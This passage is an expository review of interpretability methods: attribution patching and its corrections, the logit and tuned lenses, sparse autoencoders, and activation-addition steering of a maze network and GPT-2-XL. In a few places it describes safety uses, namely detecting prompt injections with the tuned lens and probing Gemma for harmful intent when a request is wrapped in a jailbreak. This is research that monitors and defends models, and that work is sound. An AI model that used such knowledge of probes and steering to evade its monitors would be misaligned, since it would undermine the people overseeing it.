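The third row shows the opposite error, an estimate three times too large. Nanda considered this error much less serious. Researchers can check the highest-scoring components with exact patching and discard the false positives, but they won't check a component whose score is near zero. Nanda therefore recommended using attribution patching to find candidates and more rigorous methods to confirm them.

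### What the post tested

Nanda compared estimated and exact effects in the smallest GPT-2 on indirect object identification, the task of choosing between the two names. The estimates were good for the attention heads' outputs, queries, keys, values and attention weights, and for the output of most layers, but bad for the first MLP layer and for the whole residual stream at a position. The estimates for the heads were still good enough to recover the broad outline of the circuit that other researchers had found.

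The failure on the residual stream surprised Nanda, who had expected nearly perfect estimates close to the output, where little computation remains. The cause was layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size before a layer uses it. Rescaling cancels any change in a vector's length, so the gradient along the vector's own direction is zero. This hardly matters when the patch adds a small vector in another direction. But if the patch replaces the whole vector with a perpendicular one of the same length, the estimate includes the effect of adding the new vector but not of removing the old one. Nanda suggested treating the scaling factor as a constant.

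The first MLP layer in this model seems to work as an extension of the embedding. There are only about 50,000 possible tokens, and Nanda doubted that the points between them form a smooth path that a straight line could approximate.

One of attribution patching's errors was useful because it revealed the model's backup heads. Their effects cancel out over the full change from corrupted to original, so exact patching measures little effect from them. The slope at the starting point is still large, so attribution patching estimates a large effect.

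These results came from one small model and one task, and Nanda wrote that ideally there would be much more data. He guessed that the method would also fail in early layers, in circuits that depend on MLPs, and where attention weights are close to 0 or 1. He invited others to look for important components that the method missed.

Some later papers, including the one by Kramár and colleagues, cite the post as a 2022 work because Nanda did the research that year. He worked on it at Anthropic in February and March and left it unfinished. Nanda dates the post to 4 February 2023 in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, his website's index page for these posts, and the Alignment Forum copy is later.

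### Scoring connections instead of testing them

The post expressed hope that attribution patching could help with ACDC, a project by Arthur Conmy and collaborators that searches automatically for the connections a model needs for a task. Conmy had commented on a draft of the post. Later in 2023, Syed, Rager and Conmy, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the search with a much simpler procedure, now known as edge attribution patching, which estimates the importance of every connection at once and removes the least important ones. They reported that it outperformed all existing methods, including Conmy's own, with two forward passes and one backward pass. They presented the paper at a NeurIPS workshop, and it appeared the next year at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models.

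According to Kramár and colleagues, Syed and colleagues compared methods by how well they agreed with circuits that researchers had earlier identified by hand, not by how closely their scores matched exact patching. An approximation could therefore beat a method that uses exact patching. Those circuits are a reasonable test of whether a method finds known components, but they may be incomplete. If they are, the comparison penalizes a method for finding a real component that the researchers missed.

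### Google DeepMind's search for missed components

Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, checked the approximation against exact patching. They tested Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In one of their prompt pairs, the model has to name a country, and the two prompts differ in the city, Barcelona or Beijing. Another pair is a variant of the task with two names, and a third is two unrelated pieces of text. They also used sets of prompts, including 120 pairs built from six names. They treated each MLP neuron, and each head's query, key, value and output, as a separate component at every token position.

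They ranked the components by their estimated effects, checked them in that order with exact patching, and counted the forward passes needed to find the components with the largest true effects. For comparison, they tried exact patching in random order and three methods that patch groups of components together. Attribution patching clearly needed fewer forward passes than any of these. It was only somewhat less effective on the unrelated texts, so it doesn't seem to depend on a carefully matched pair.

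However, attribution patching missed some important components, and Kramár and colleagues identified two causes. One is saturation, as in the second row of the table above. The misses were especially common among queries and keys, which feed directly into the attention softmax. The fix is to compute the new attention weights exactly and use the straight-line estimate only for the rest of the network. For all queries and keys together, this takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

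The other cause is cancellation. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and the two effects may nearly cancel. Suppose the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If attribution patching overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10 per cent, giving −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

To deal with this, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Blocking a layer that carries the indirect effect prevents the cancellation. The three neurons whose estimates improved most had direct effects of 5.35, 12.2 and 0 times their total effect, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons that have any direct effect. The first two fit the explanation well. The third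 has no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between two indirect routes.

With both repairs, the method is called AtP\*. On single prompt pairs in the largest model, it found the most important components with less compute than the original method. The second repair is less useful on large sets of prompts, because cancellations depend on the particular pair and tend to average out. For such sets, Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend the softmax repair alone for attention components and the original method for neurons.

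The paper also provides a check for important components that the method still misses. The check patches random subsets of the low-scoring components and uses a statistical test to put an upper limit on the largest effect any one of them could have, so researchers can get some assurance without testing every component.

Exact patching is a clear standard, but it is only one possible definition of importance. Like ablation, it understates the importance of components that later layers can compensate for, and an estimate that matched it perfectly would do the same. Kramár and colleagues also tested only how well the estimates ranked components, not how close the estimated sizes were, since researchers can measure the top components exactly afterwards.

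### Integrated gradients and second-order corrections

A natural remedy for a misleading slope is to measure it in several places. Integrated gradients, a method from 2017 for explaining a network's predictions, averages the gradient along the whole path between two values. If $\delta = a_{\text{orig}} - a_{\text{corr}}$, then

$$f(a_{\text{orig}}) - f(a_{\text{corr}}) = \int_0^1 \nabla f(a_{\text{corr}} + t\delta)\cdot\delta \; dt.$$

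The integral is exact, but a program approximates it with a limited number of steps. In the example from −6 to 6, the average of ten evenly spaced slopes is 0.995, which is correct to three decimal places. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe how Michael Hanna and colleagues added integrated gradients to edge attribution patching to find circuits that reproduce the model's behaviour more faithfully. The disadvantage is that if every head needs its own path, the method again needs several passes per head instead of three in total.

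Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, propose a cheaper correction. They add the next term of the Taylor series, which describes how the slope itself changes along the patch:

$$\nabla f(a_{\text{corr}})\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\mathsf T} H \delta.$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. One additional backward pass gives the product $H\delta$ without writing out $H$ itself. For a large change, the method splits the path into several steps and corrects each one. In the example from −6 to 6, a single correction raises the estimate from 0.03 to only 0.21, but five steps give 0.99.

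They compared these methods with exact patching on 14 combinations of model and task. The table shows some of the results for attention heads. The error is the average over the five most important components, as a percentage of the range of true effects. "Names" is the task from Nanda's post. In "facts", the model has to supply a fact, and in "later year", it has to complete a span of years.

| Model and task | Original estimate | One correction | Five corrections | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
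|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| GPT-2, later year | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% | 33.0% |
| Pythia 410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | Too costly |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | Too costly |

On the nine smaller combinations where Zhang and Wang could run everything, five corrections took about as much compute as ten steps of integrated gradients. The two methods tied on seven combinations, and the corrections did better on the other two. For the models with 8 billion parameters or more, Zhang and Wang estimated that integrated gradients would take about 25 days per task on one graphics processor.

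The results on factual questions are much less encouraging. Both refined methods should approach the exact answer as the number of steps grows, but on Gemma their error stops falling at about 40 per cent. On Pythia's name task, integrated gradients did no better with about 40 passes per head than with ten. Either some effects change so abruptly that even these steps are too coarse, or the error has another source that extra steps don't remove.

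Large errors in the estimated effect sizes don't necessarily make the ranking unreliable. Gemma's factual task had one of the largest errors in the table, but the ranking from the original estimate still agreed fairly well with the exact one (a Kendall correlation of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement). On GPT-2's name task, the original method found 19 of the 20 most important heads. One head that detects repeated names ranked seventh in the exact measurement but 27th in the estimate, which understated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The correction moved it to twelfth.

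That head is the kind of miss Nanda had worried about. Zhang and Wang use the size of the correction as a warning by dividing the second-order term by the original estimate. A large ratio means the curve bends so much that the estimate is suspect. The missed head had a ratio of 1.32, well above their threshold of 0.3, and the ratio in the example from −6 to 6 is about 6. On Pythia 410M, the threshold caught 89 per cent of the components with errors above 50 per cent. But it flagged 40 per cent of all components, and only about a third of those had errors that large.

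Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error to the network after the patched component, and argue that earlier repairs such as AtP\* deal only with the non-linearity right next to it. In their measurements, the curvature of the whole remaining network was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and the two were practically uncorrelated. This doesn't contradict DeepMind's results, because Kramár and colleagues patched queries and keys separately, which feed directly into the softmax, whereas Zhang and Wang scored whole heads. Zhang and Wang left AtP\* out of their comparison because it works with different units, so their results don't establish whether it is better or worse than their own method.

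The choice of unit also affects how other recent methods rank. GIM, published in 2026, changes how gradients pass through the softmax and is designed to find faithful circuits, meaning sets of connections that reproduce the model's behaviour by themselves. MIB, a 2025 benchmark, scores methods on such circuits. When Zhang and Wang tested GIM on individual components instead, it was less accurate than the original attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations. They note that this result is not evidence against using GIM to find circuits.

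Researchers still use the original method widely, including to trace circuits made of sparse autoencoder features in large models. One of the newest variants, Guided-AP, measures a few components exactly, uses those measurements to learn how the fast estimates tend to be wrong, and adjusts the scores of all the other components.

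## The logit lens and sparse autoencoders: methods first judged by how readable their output was

The logit lens and sparse autoencoders both turn a language model's activations into something a person can read. The logit lens produces a ranking of possible next tokens. A sparse autoencoder produces a short list of active features, which people can label by looking at the texts that activate them. Nobody knows the true content of an activation, so researchers could not check either method's output against an exact measurement, as they can with attribution patching. Early judgements of both methods on language models therefore relied heavily on whether the output made sense.

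### Decoding GPT-2 before its last layer

In August 2020 nostalgebraist took the last step of GPT-2's computation, normalisation followed by the output matrix $W_U$, and applied it to the residual stream after earlier layers:

$$z_\ell = \text{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)\,W_U.$$

This gives every token in the vocabulary a score at layer $\ell$, as if the remaining layers added nothing. It requires no training.

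nostalgebraist ran the largest GPT-2 on the abstract of the paper that introduced GPT-3, which describes "an autoregressive language model with 175 billion parameters". Two of the predictions developed as follows:

| Text so far | Guess at an earlier layer | Final prediction | Actual next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| "… GPT-3, an aut" | "oreceptor" | "oregressive" | "oregressive" |
| "… model with 175" | "million" | a comma | "billion" |

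Both early guesses are wrong but sensible. The first few layers typically gave either nonsense or simple guesses of the right word type, and by the middle of the network the eventual answer was among the top candidates. But when the text repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", the model settled on the second "plasma" only in its last few layers.

nostalgebraist also concluded that the model discards the input token almost at once, because the distribution after the first layer was already closer to the final output than to the input. The measure was KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions but gives different values depending on which one comes first. Two commenters suggested measuring from the input instead. The jump then turned out to be far smaller, and the input token often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of 50,257. nostalgebraist added these plots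 to the post, which had warned from the start that the lens captures only part of the information in the activations.

### Failures on other models and the tuned lens

nostalgebraist pointed out that a model could do exactly the same computation as GPT-2 and still be unreadable through the lens, for example if each layer rotated the vector before doing anything else. The vector would hold the same information, but $W_U$ would no longer decode it. He guessed that GPT-2 keeps a consistent format because each layer only adds to the residual stream, and because weight decay favours many small changes over a few large ones.

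The logit lens works less consistently on other models. In 2021, nostalgebraist found that it extracted little from GPT-Neo, an open model family, and tried to fix this by keeping the model's last layer as part of the decoder. Belrose and colleagues found that even this version gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 in a GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion parameters. On two other open models, BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token in more than half the layers was often the input token, which a reader could easily mistake for a finding about the model rather than a limitation of the lens.

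The logit lens is also biased towards some tokens, whatever the text is about. When each token's probability was averaged over a large amount of text, the averages at most layers of the GPT-Neo model differed from those of the final output by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the outputs of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differ by only 0.0068 bits.

The tuned lens corrects each layer's vector before decoding it:

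$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LayerNorm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\,W_U.$$

The vector $b_\ell$ accounts for what the remaining layers add on average, and the matrix $A_\ell$ converts the directions used by layer $\ell$ into those used by the final layer. Belrose and colleagues trained both to match the model's own final distribution rather than the actual next token, so the training doesn't reward the lens for learning facts about language that the model lacks. The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted the next token better on every model family they tested, with models of up to 20 billion parameters.

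Because the tuned lens is trained, it could do some of the model's computation itself. To test this, Belrose and colleagues found the directions that most influenced the lens and removed them from the model's activations. At layer 18 of a Pythia model, directions with more influence on the lens also tended to have more influence on the model (a rank correlation of 0.89), and they found none that mattered to the lens but not to the model. This is good evidence that the lens relies on information the model uses, but it doesn't show that the model has already made the decoded prediction at that layer.

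As a practical test, "Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" used the lens to detect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in the input to make a model misbehave. Its results on nine tasks were often nearly perfect, but a simpler baseline that measures how unusual the middle layer's activations are was also often nearly perfect. The tuned lens did better than this baseline on one task and worse on two.

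### Superposition and the 2022 interim report

Both lenses describe activations only in terms of tokens. Sparse autoencoders were meant to find whatever features the model uses, including those in superposition, where a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small networks can do this if few features are active at once. For example, a plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, but three features can share it if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active with strength 1, projecting onto the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting negative values to zero leaves only the active feature, at the correct strength. When two are active with strength 1, the projections are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both appear at half strength. This interference is a drawback of superposition, but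 it is rare if features are rarely active together.

Superposition would explain why single neurons often respond to unrelated things. It also rules out standard methods that find at most as many directions as there are dimensions. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, proposed a simple alternative in December 2022 in Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. Their network has one hidden layer, usually wider than its input. For an activation vector $x$, it computes

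$$c = \text{ReLU}(Wx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = Dc,$$

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The columns of $D$ are the learned features, each of length 1, and $c$ contains their strengths. Apart from scaling, training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \alpha \sum_j c_j.$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second, an L1 penalty, favours using few features. For the point (1, 1), the L1 penalty is 2 if the network uses a horizontal and a vertical feature, but 1.41 if it uses a single diagonal one.

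The researchers first tested the method on artificial data, for which they knew the right answer. They chose 512 random directions in 256 dimensions and made each data point a weighted sum of about five of them. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. If $f_1,\dots,f_n$ are the true features and $d_j$ the learned ones, the recovery score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_j \, \cos(f_i, d_j),$$

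or how closely the best match points in the same direction as each true feature, on average. A perfect score is 1. The score doesn't penalise extra or duplicate features.

The autoencoder recovered almost all the features when $\alpha$ was between about 0.03 and 0.3 and there were one to eight times as many learned features as true ones. This surprised the researchers, who had thought the network might reconstruct the data well using the wrong features. That did happen when the penalty was too low, so a good reconstruction isn't enough to show that the features are right.

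### From known features to readable ones

Calculating the recovery score requires knowing the true features, which nobody knows for a language model, so Conjecture's researchers looked for indirect signs. One was hidden units that never activate, which appeared on the artificial data when the autoencoder had more units than it needed. They also compared autoencoders of different sizes, on the theory that these were likely to agree only if they had found the true features.

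They then trained autoencoders on MLP activations from a six-layer language model with 31 million parameters. Even the largest autoencoders had no inactive units, and autoencoders of different sizes often learned quite different features. They called this "very weak, tentative evidence" that the model had more than 100,000 features in superposition, and said they couldn't tell whether they had found the right ones. In a later review of the post, Sharkey suspected that the autoencoders had not trained long enough and regretted giving a number, because many people had read too much into it. *Replication Conjecture's sparse coding in toy models*, posted in June 2023, reproduced only the artificial-data results.

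Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied the method mainly to the residual streams of two Pythia models. Sharkey supervised the project. The ICLR proceedings list the authors in a different order, so the paper also appears as Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024).

They measured readability with a procedure from OpenAI. GPT-4 saw passages that strongly activated a feature and wrote a description of it. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the feature's activations on other passages, half of them chosen at random. The correlation between predicted and actual activations was the score. These are the first five features from one layer, in arbitrary order:

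| GPT-4's description | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of names, especially surnames | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter W and words that begin with it | 0.55 |
| The number 5 and, less strongly, personal names and some nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and court cases | 0.19 |

All five descriptions sound plausible, but the one about actions had no predictive value. On average, the learned features still scored much higher than random directions, single entries of the residual stream and two standard decompositions. This advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last one, possibly because features there are easier to explain by their effect on the output, which GPT-4 was not given.

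Cunningham and colleagues also intervened on the model, so readability was not their only evidence. Removing a feature that responds to apostrophes mainly lowered the score of "s" as the next token, as expected. On the task with two names from the earlier sections, they could change the model's answer by patching fewer features than a standard decomposition required.

However, the reconstructions lost a lot of information. When the researchers replaced the activations at one layer of the smaller model with the autoencoder's reconstructions, perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between) rose from 25 to 40. They also found a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, with no clearly correct point, and took this as some evidence that activations have no single right decomposition. If so, comparing autoencoders of different sizes cannot identify a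 right decomposition.

The large laboratories put a lot of work into sparse autoencoders. In 2023, Anthropic researchers trained autoencoders with up to about 131,000 features on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer. In April 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said that scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models was one of its two main goals. The team later released Gemma Scope, a collection of autoencoders for Google's open Gemma 2 models.

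*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports that autoencoders get broadly similar scores on the usual quality measures whether the transformer is trained or has random weights, across model sizes and layers. Even a random network's activations depend on the text, so an autoencoder could find readable features for particular words. A high score is poor evidence that a feature reflects anything the model learned, though the features of trained models may still be meaningful. Early probing research had run into the same problem with random embeddings.

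### Google DeepMind's negative results

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on the forum that sparse autoencoders had done worse than linear probes at a practical task. They argued that if the method was a real advance, it should already make possible something that was hard before, or at least compete with established methods.

The researchers trained the probes to detect harmful intent in requests to a Gemma 2 chat model with 9 billion parameters. A harmful request still counted as harmful if it included a jailbreak, which is text designed to get a model to comply, whether or not the jailbreak worked. Some harmless prompts contained a harmful request but asked only for something like its word count. The training set had 4,046 prompts, and the test set had 3,850 from other datasets, with new jailbreaks and new harmless tasks involving harmful requests.

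The ordinary linear probe worked better on unfamiliar prompts than probes limited to a few readable autoencoder features. They had expected the opposite, because an ordinary probe can use every dimension of the residual stream and so might learn accidental patterns in the training data, while a probe limited to a few features seemed more likely to find the concept itself. They scored probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing. The ordinary probe scored 1.0 on the training data and over 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. A probe with about twenty features fit the training data and did well on similar new prompts, but was distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones.

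The autoencoders had learned from ordinary text, so the team trained them further on chat data, which closed only about half the gap. To check whether the autoencoders were losing relevant information, the team also trained ordinary linear probes on the reconstructed activations. The table shows how much lower the AUROC of these probes was than that of probes on the original activations.

| Autoencoder | Training prompts | Similar new prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
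|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| After further training on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The loss is negligible on familiar data and appears only when the prompts change, so a test on familiar prompts would have missed it.

The autoencoders did help clean up the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless training set contained questions. The team removed such differences before the comparison. This probably helped the linear probe too, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair to the autoencoders. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could reveal similar problems in datasets.

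Kantamneni and colleagues tested autoencoder probes on many more datasets and found no consistent advantage over baselines. Their forum summary, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, describes the results as "substantially more negative" than those in a post a few months earlier. Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both projects, so the two were not fully independent. Smith and colleagues also mention an Anthropic study on biological misuse in which autoencoder probes had a slight advantage.

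The DeepMind team decided to give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in them. The team based its decision on this experiment, several failed applications and the method's known defects. It still expected sparse autoencoders to be useful for exploring unexplained behaviour.

The same post criticised averaging readability scores over all features. Most of an autoencoder's features could each respond to one particular pair of tokens, while the small remainder do nearly all the reconstruction. The average score would then be excellent because token pairs are easy to describe, even though the features that matter on a typical text would be unreadable. The team recommended giving more weight to features that are active more often.

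### Disagreement over the test

Sam Marks, who had used sparse autoencoders in earlier research, objected that the experiment didn't test whether autoencoders represent concepts clearly. Marks argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not help a sparse probe on unfamiliar prompts, because the probe's performance also depends on whether a few concepts are enough to define harmful intent. In Marks's view, a linear probe used only as a classifier isn't an interpretability method, so its success was evidence against the need for interpretability in general. Marks thought a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the features to choose which ones a classifier may rely on.

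One of the post's authors replied that detecting harmful intent matters in practice, so it counts against autoencoders if they fail where linear probes succeed. The size of the gap suggested that the autoencoders had missed the right concept. Another reader suggested that the model's concept might differ slightly from the benchmark's, in which case an autoencoder could represent the model correctly and still lose to a probe trained on the benchmark's labels. This reader proposed predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse a request.

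Marks is right that the experiment's result could reflect either a bad autoencoder or an unsuitable task, but it is still strong evidence against the hope that readable features would make better detectors. Much of the remaining disagreement was about what to expect from sparse autoencoders. A member of the DeepMind team compared them to clustering, which can suggest hypotheses without revealing a model's true components. Marks agreed and had never expected more of them. He accepted that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate list of a model's features had good reason to change their minds.

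### The Jacobian lens in 2026

Researchers still use sparse autoencoders in 2026, including to trace circuits and steer models, but Anthropic has also returned to the idea of a lens. Its Jacobian lens multiplies an activation by a matrix of derivatives that describes how small changes at that layer affect the final layer. It then applies the usual normalisation and output matrix, as *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* explains. Anthropic's researchers argue that the resulting words name concepts involved in the model's current computation, rather than repeating the input or predicting the next token.

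*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a forum post by a self-described beginner, compares the Jacobian lens with the logit lens on 60 prompts. The Jacobian lens ranked the model's eventual next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in the smallest GPT-2, and at 22 of 23 in the next size up. It also did worse at predicting tokens further ahead. This is weak evidence against Anthropic's claim, because the Jacobian lens is not meant to predict the next token and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. The author also estimated the matrix from at most 150 text sequences, while the original research used about 1,000.

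In one of the author's variations, which kept only the largest 1 per cent of the matrix's entries, the Jacobian lens did misleadingly well. It beat the logit lens at seven of the 11 layers, but when the author looked at its top guesses, there were only nine different tokens across all 60 prompts. All nine were filler, such as commas and spaces, which rank fairly well on almost any text.

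## Activation addition: steering a maze network and GPT-2-XL

Activation addition changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations while it runs, without changing its weights. The vector is the difference between the model's activations on two inputs. Alexander Turner and collaborators introduced the method in two forum posts in 2023, one in March about a maze-solving network and one in May about GPT-2-XL.

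Anyone with the model can test whether a steering vector changes behaviour as predicted, whereas people reading the output of the logit lens or sparse autoencoders had to judge whether it made sense. The predictions held in many of the posts' examples. When researchers later compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning, steering usually did worse.

### The cheese vector

Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained the maze network by reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever a simulated mouse reached a piece of cheese. The network has 3.5 million parameters in 15 convolutional layers and receives an image of the whole maze at every step. In training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five area at the top right. When the cheese is somewhere else, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right.

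Turner's group wanted to make the mouse ignore the cheese without retraining the network. Their procedure had four steps:

1. Place the mouse on its starting square, run the network on a maze with cheese, and store the activations about halfway through. These are 32,768 numbers, arranged in 128 grids (channels) of 16 by 16.
2. Remove the cheese from the image and run the network again.
3. Subtract the second set of activations from the first. The result is the cheese vector for that maze.
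4. Wherever the mouse goes in that maze, subtract the cheese vector from the activations at the same layer, then let the network finish its computation.

If $A(s)$ stands for the activations with the mouse on square $s$ and cheese in the maze, $A_0(s)$ for the same without cheese, and $s_0$ for the starting square, the modified activations are

$$A'(s) = A(s) - \big(A(s_0) - A_0(s_0)\big).$$

On the starting square this equals $A_0(s_0)$, so the edit is exactly the same as removing the cheese. On other squares the terms don't cancel, so the edit may not work there.

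The group measured this at decision squares, where the path to the cheese separates from the path to the top right. Over 100 mazes, the median probability of a step towards the cheese fell from 0.81 to 0.03, and the mouse mostly went towards the top right instead. A random vector of similar size made the mouse's movements incoherent, so the effect depended on the choice of vector.

Adding the vector did almost nothing, which counts against the group's first idea, that it might represent a general motivation to seek cheese. A vector from one maze also usually failed in another, unless the cheese was in nearly the same place. Peli Grietzer, one of the researchers, suggested that the vector means roughly "there is cheese here". On this reading, subtracting it hides the cheese from the network, and adding it changes little because the network has already detected the cheese. In many mazes, though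 not all, subtracting the vector and removing the cheese led to identical behaviour. The evidence therefore favours the view that subtracting the vector changes what the network detects rather than its goals.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) traced the cheese's location to eleven of the 128 channels. They then replaced those channels' activations with activations from a different maze. This changed the most likely move at the decision square in 11 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40 per cent when it was in a different place.

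Setting one number in one channel to 5.5 often drew the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze, though some places were hard to reach this way. Editing all eleven channels worked slightly better, but not as well as moving the cheese itself, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese. Mini and colleagues also computed a "top-right" vector from two versions of a maze. Adding the vector drew the mouse further into the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away.

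The March post also conjectured that the same arithmetic could change important properties of other models, for example with a "niceness" vector. Turner put the probability that the technique could quickly modify a language model's values at 60 per cent, lowered it to 35 per cent when other vectors failed in the maze, and raised it to 65 per cent a few days later.

### "Love" minus "Hate"

The May post applied the idea to GPT-2-XL. The post's best-known example works as follows:

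1. Run the model on the prompt "Love" and store the residual stream at every token position just before layer 6.
2. Do the same with "Hate". If one prompt has fewer tokens, pad it with spaces.
3. Subtract the second set of activations from the first and multiply the result by 5.
4. Run the model on a new prompt, "I hate you because", and stop just before layer 6.
5. Add the scaled difference to the residual stream at the first few positions, then let the model continue and generate text as usual.

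At each of these positions, the new activation is

$$h' = h + c\,(h_{+} - h_{-}),$$

where $h_{+}$ comes from "Love", $h_{-}$ from "Hate", and $c$ is the coefficient, here 5. All the prompts start with the same marker token, so the difference at that position is zero and the edit begins at the next one. Attention heads in later layers then carry its effect to the rest of the text.

GPT-2-XL continued the prompt with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen" without steering, and with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever" when steered. The researchers said they had picked the best of about three completions for such examples, and they published notebooks in which readers could generate their own.

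The post also reported failures. Adding "Love" without subtracting anything produced rather unloving text, even with a coefficient of 10, but subtracting even the activations for a single space helped. This is probably because the activations on any short prompt have a lot in common, which the subtraction removes. No vector found in an hour's search made the model write French. "Anger" minus "Calm" worked, but the same words in lower case with a leading space had little effect, even though the vector was not unusually short. The model also failed to follow a conditional instruction to add a special phrase after the word "goose".

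The right coefficient was hard to predict. A vector for talking about weddings worked at 4 and produced broken text at 100, but the anger vector still gave readable text at 2,000. The researchers could not explain the difference.

### The wedding tests

Selected completions cannot show how often steering works or what it damages, so the researchers measured perplexity on GPT-4-written sentences about weddings and about the shipping industry. Their steering vector was the difference between the activations for " weddings" and for a space, added with a coefficient of 1. If the vector promotes the topic without harming the model, perplexity should fall on the wedding sentences and stay the same on the shipping sentences. This happened at layers 10 to 17. Adding the vector before layer 9 clearly raised perplexity on the shipping sentences.

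The researchers tested whether the vector simply acts like an extra word in the prompt by putting the token " weddings" in front of each sentence instead. Perplexity fell again on the wedding sentences, but it rose on the shipping sentences, so the two interventions are not equivalent. The researchers pointed out that nobody who wanted text about weddings would write such a prompt. The test therefore doesn't show whether steering is better than a sensible instruction.

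In a second test, the researchers took the difference between the embeddings of "Anger" and "Calm", before any layer had processed them, and added it at layer 20. The completions were hardly any angrier than normal. A vector taken just before layer 2 worked better, but not as well as the one from layer 20, even when scaled to the same length. The layers in between must therefore compute something the steering depends on.

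Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Activation Addition*, repeated the perplexity test on sentences from 300,000 web documents, half of them related to weddings. They also tried the wedding vector at every layer while GPT-2-XL generated text. At the best layer, more than 90 per cent of completions succeeded, compared with about 2 per cent without steering. An earlier version of the paper, *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023), counts a completion as successful if it contains a wedding-related word.

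That is a low standard, which even incoherent text can meet. Layer 6 worked best for this purpose, but it is in the range where the post had found damage to unrelated text. On a wider set of topics, with a coefficient of 2 and GPT-4o-mini judging relevance, the improvement was only 5 to 25 per cent.

### Evidence about representation

These experiments are good evidence that GPT-2-XL represents some properties linearly. They are stronger evidence than a probe's results, because a probe can find information that a network never uses. When adding the same vector to many prompts has the predicted effect on the output, the later layers must respond to something in that direction. By comparison, a random vector the same length as the anger vector at a coefficient of 1 made no visible difference to the completions, and one ten times as long shifted them noticeably but left them coherent.

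The love vector contains everything that differs between the activations on the two prompts, so its success doesn't show that it represents only love. When the researchers added the wedding vector at the last token of a prompt, the model's top predictions for the next word included "party", "ceremony" and "dress". A reader noticed that these words often follow "wedding". The vector therefore carries information about the next word as well as the topic.

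Steering with a large vector also doesn't show that the model normally relies on that direction. At a coefficient of 10, the anger vector was almost ten times as long as the activations the researchers added it to. After layer normalisation, about ten elevenths of the activation at those positions came from the vector. Surprisingly, the model still produced sensible sentences.

### Toxicity and sentiment against other methods

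Judging whether steering is useful in practice requires comparing it with other ways of getting the same behaviour. In the latest version of their paper, Turner and colleagues used "love" minus "hate" at layer 6, with a coefficient of 3, to make a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters less toxic. They tested it on RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of sentence openings that tend to lead to toxic text, and on posts from /pol/, a message board notorious for hateful content. They scored toxicity with an automatic service and measured disfluency as the perplexity that a separate language model assigns to the generated text. Lower is better for both.

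| Method | RealToxicityPrompts: toxicity | Disfluency | /pol/: toxicity | Disfluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.127 | 16.0 | 0.323 | 19.3 |
| Activation addition | 0.101 | 20.4 | 0.305 | 48.0 |
| SelfDebias | 0.123 | 18.2 | 0.299 | 22.8 |
| FUDGE | 0.103 | 16.2 | 0.269 | 20.5 |
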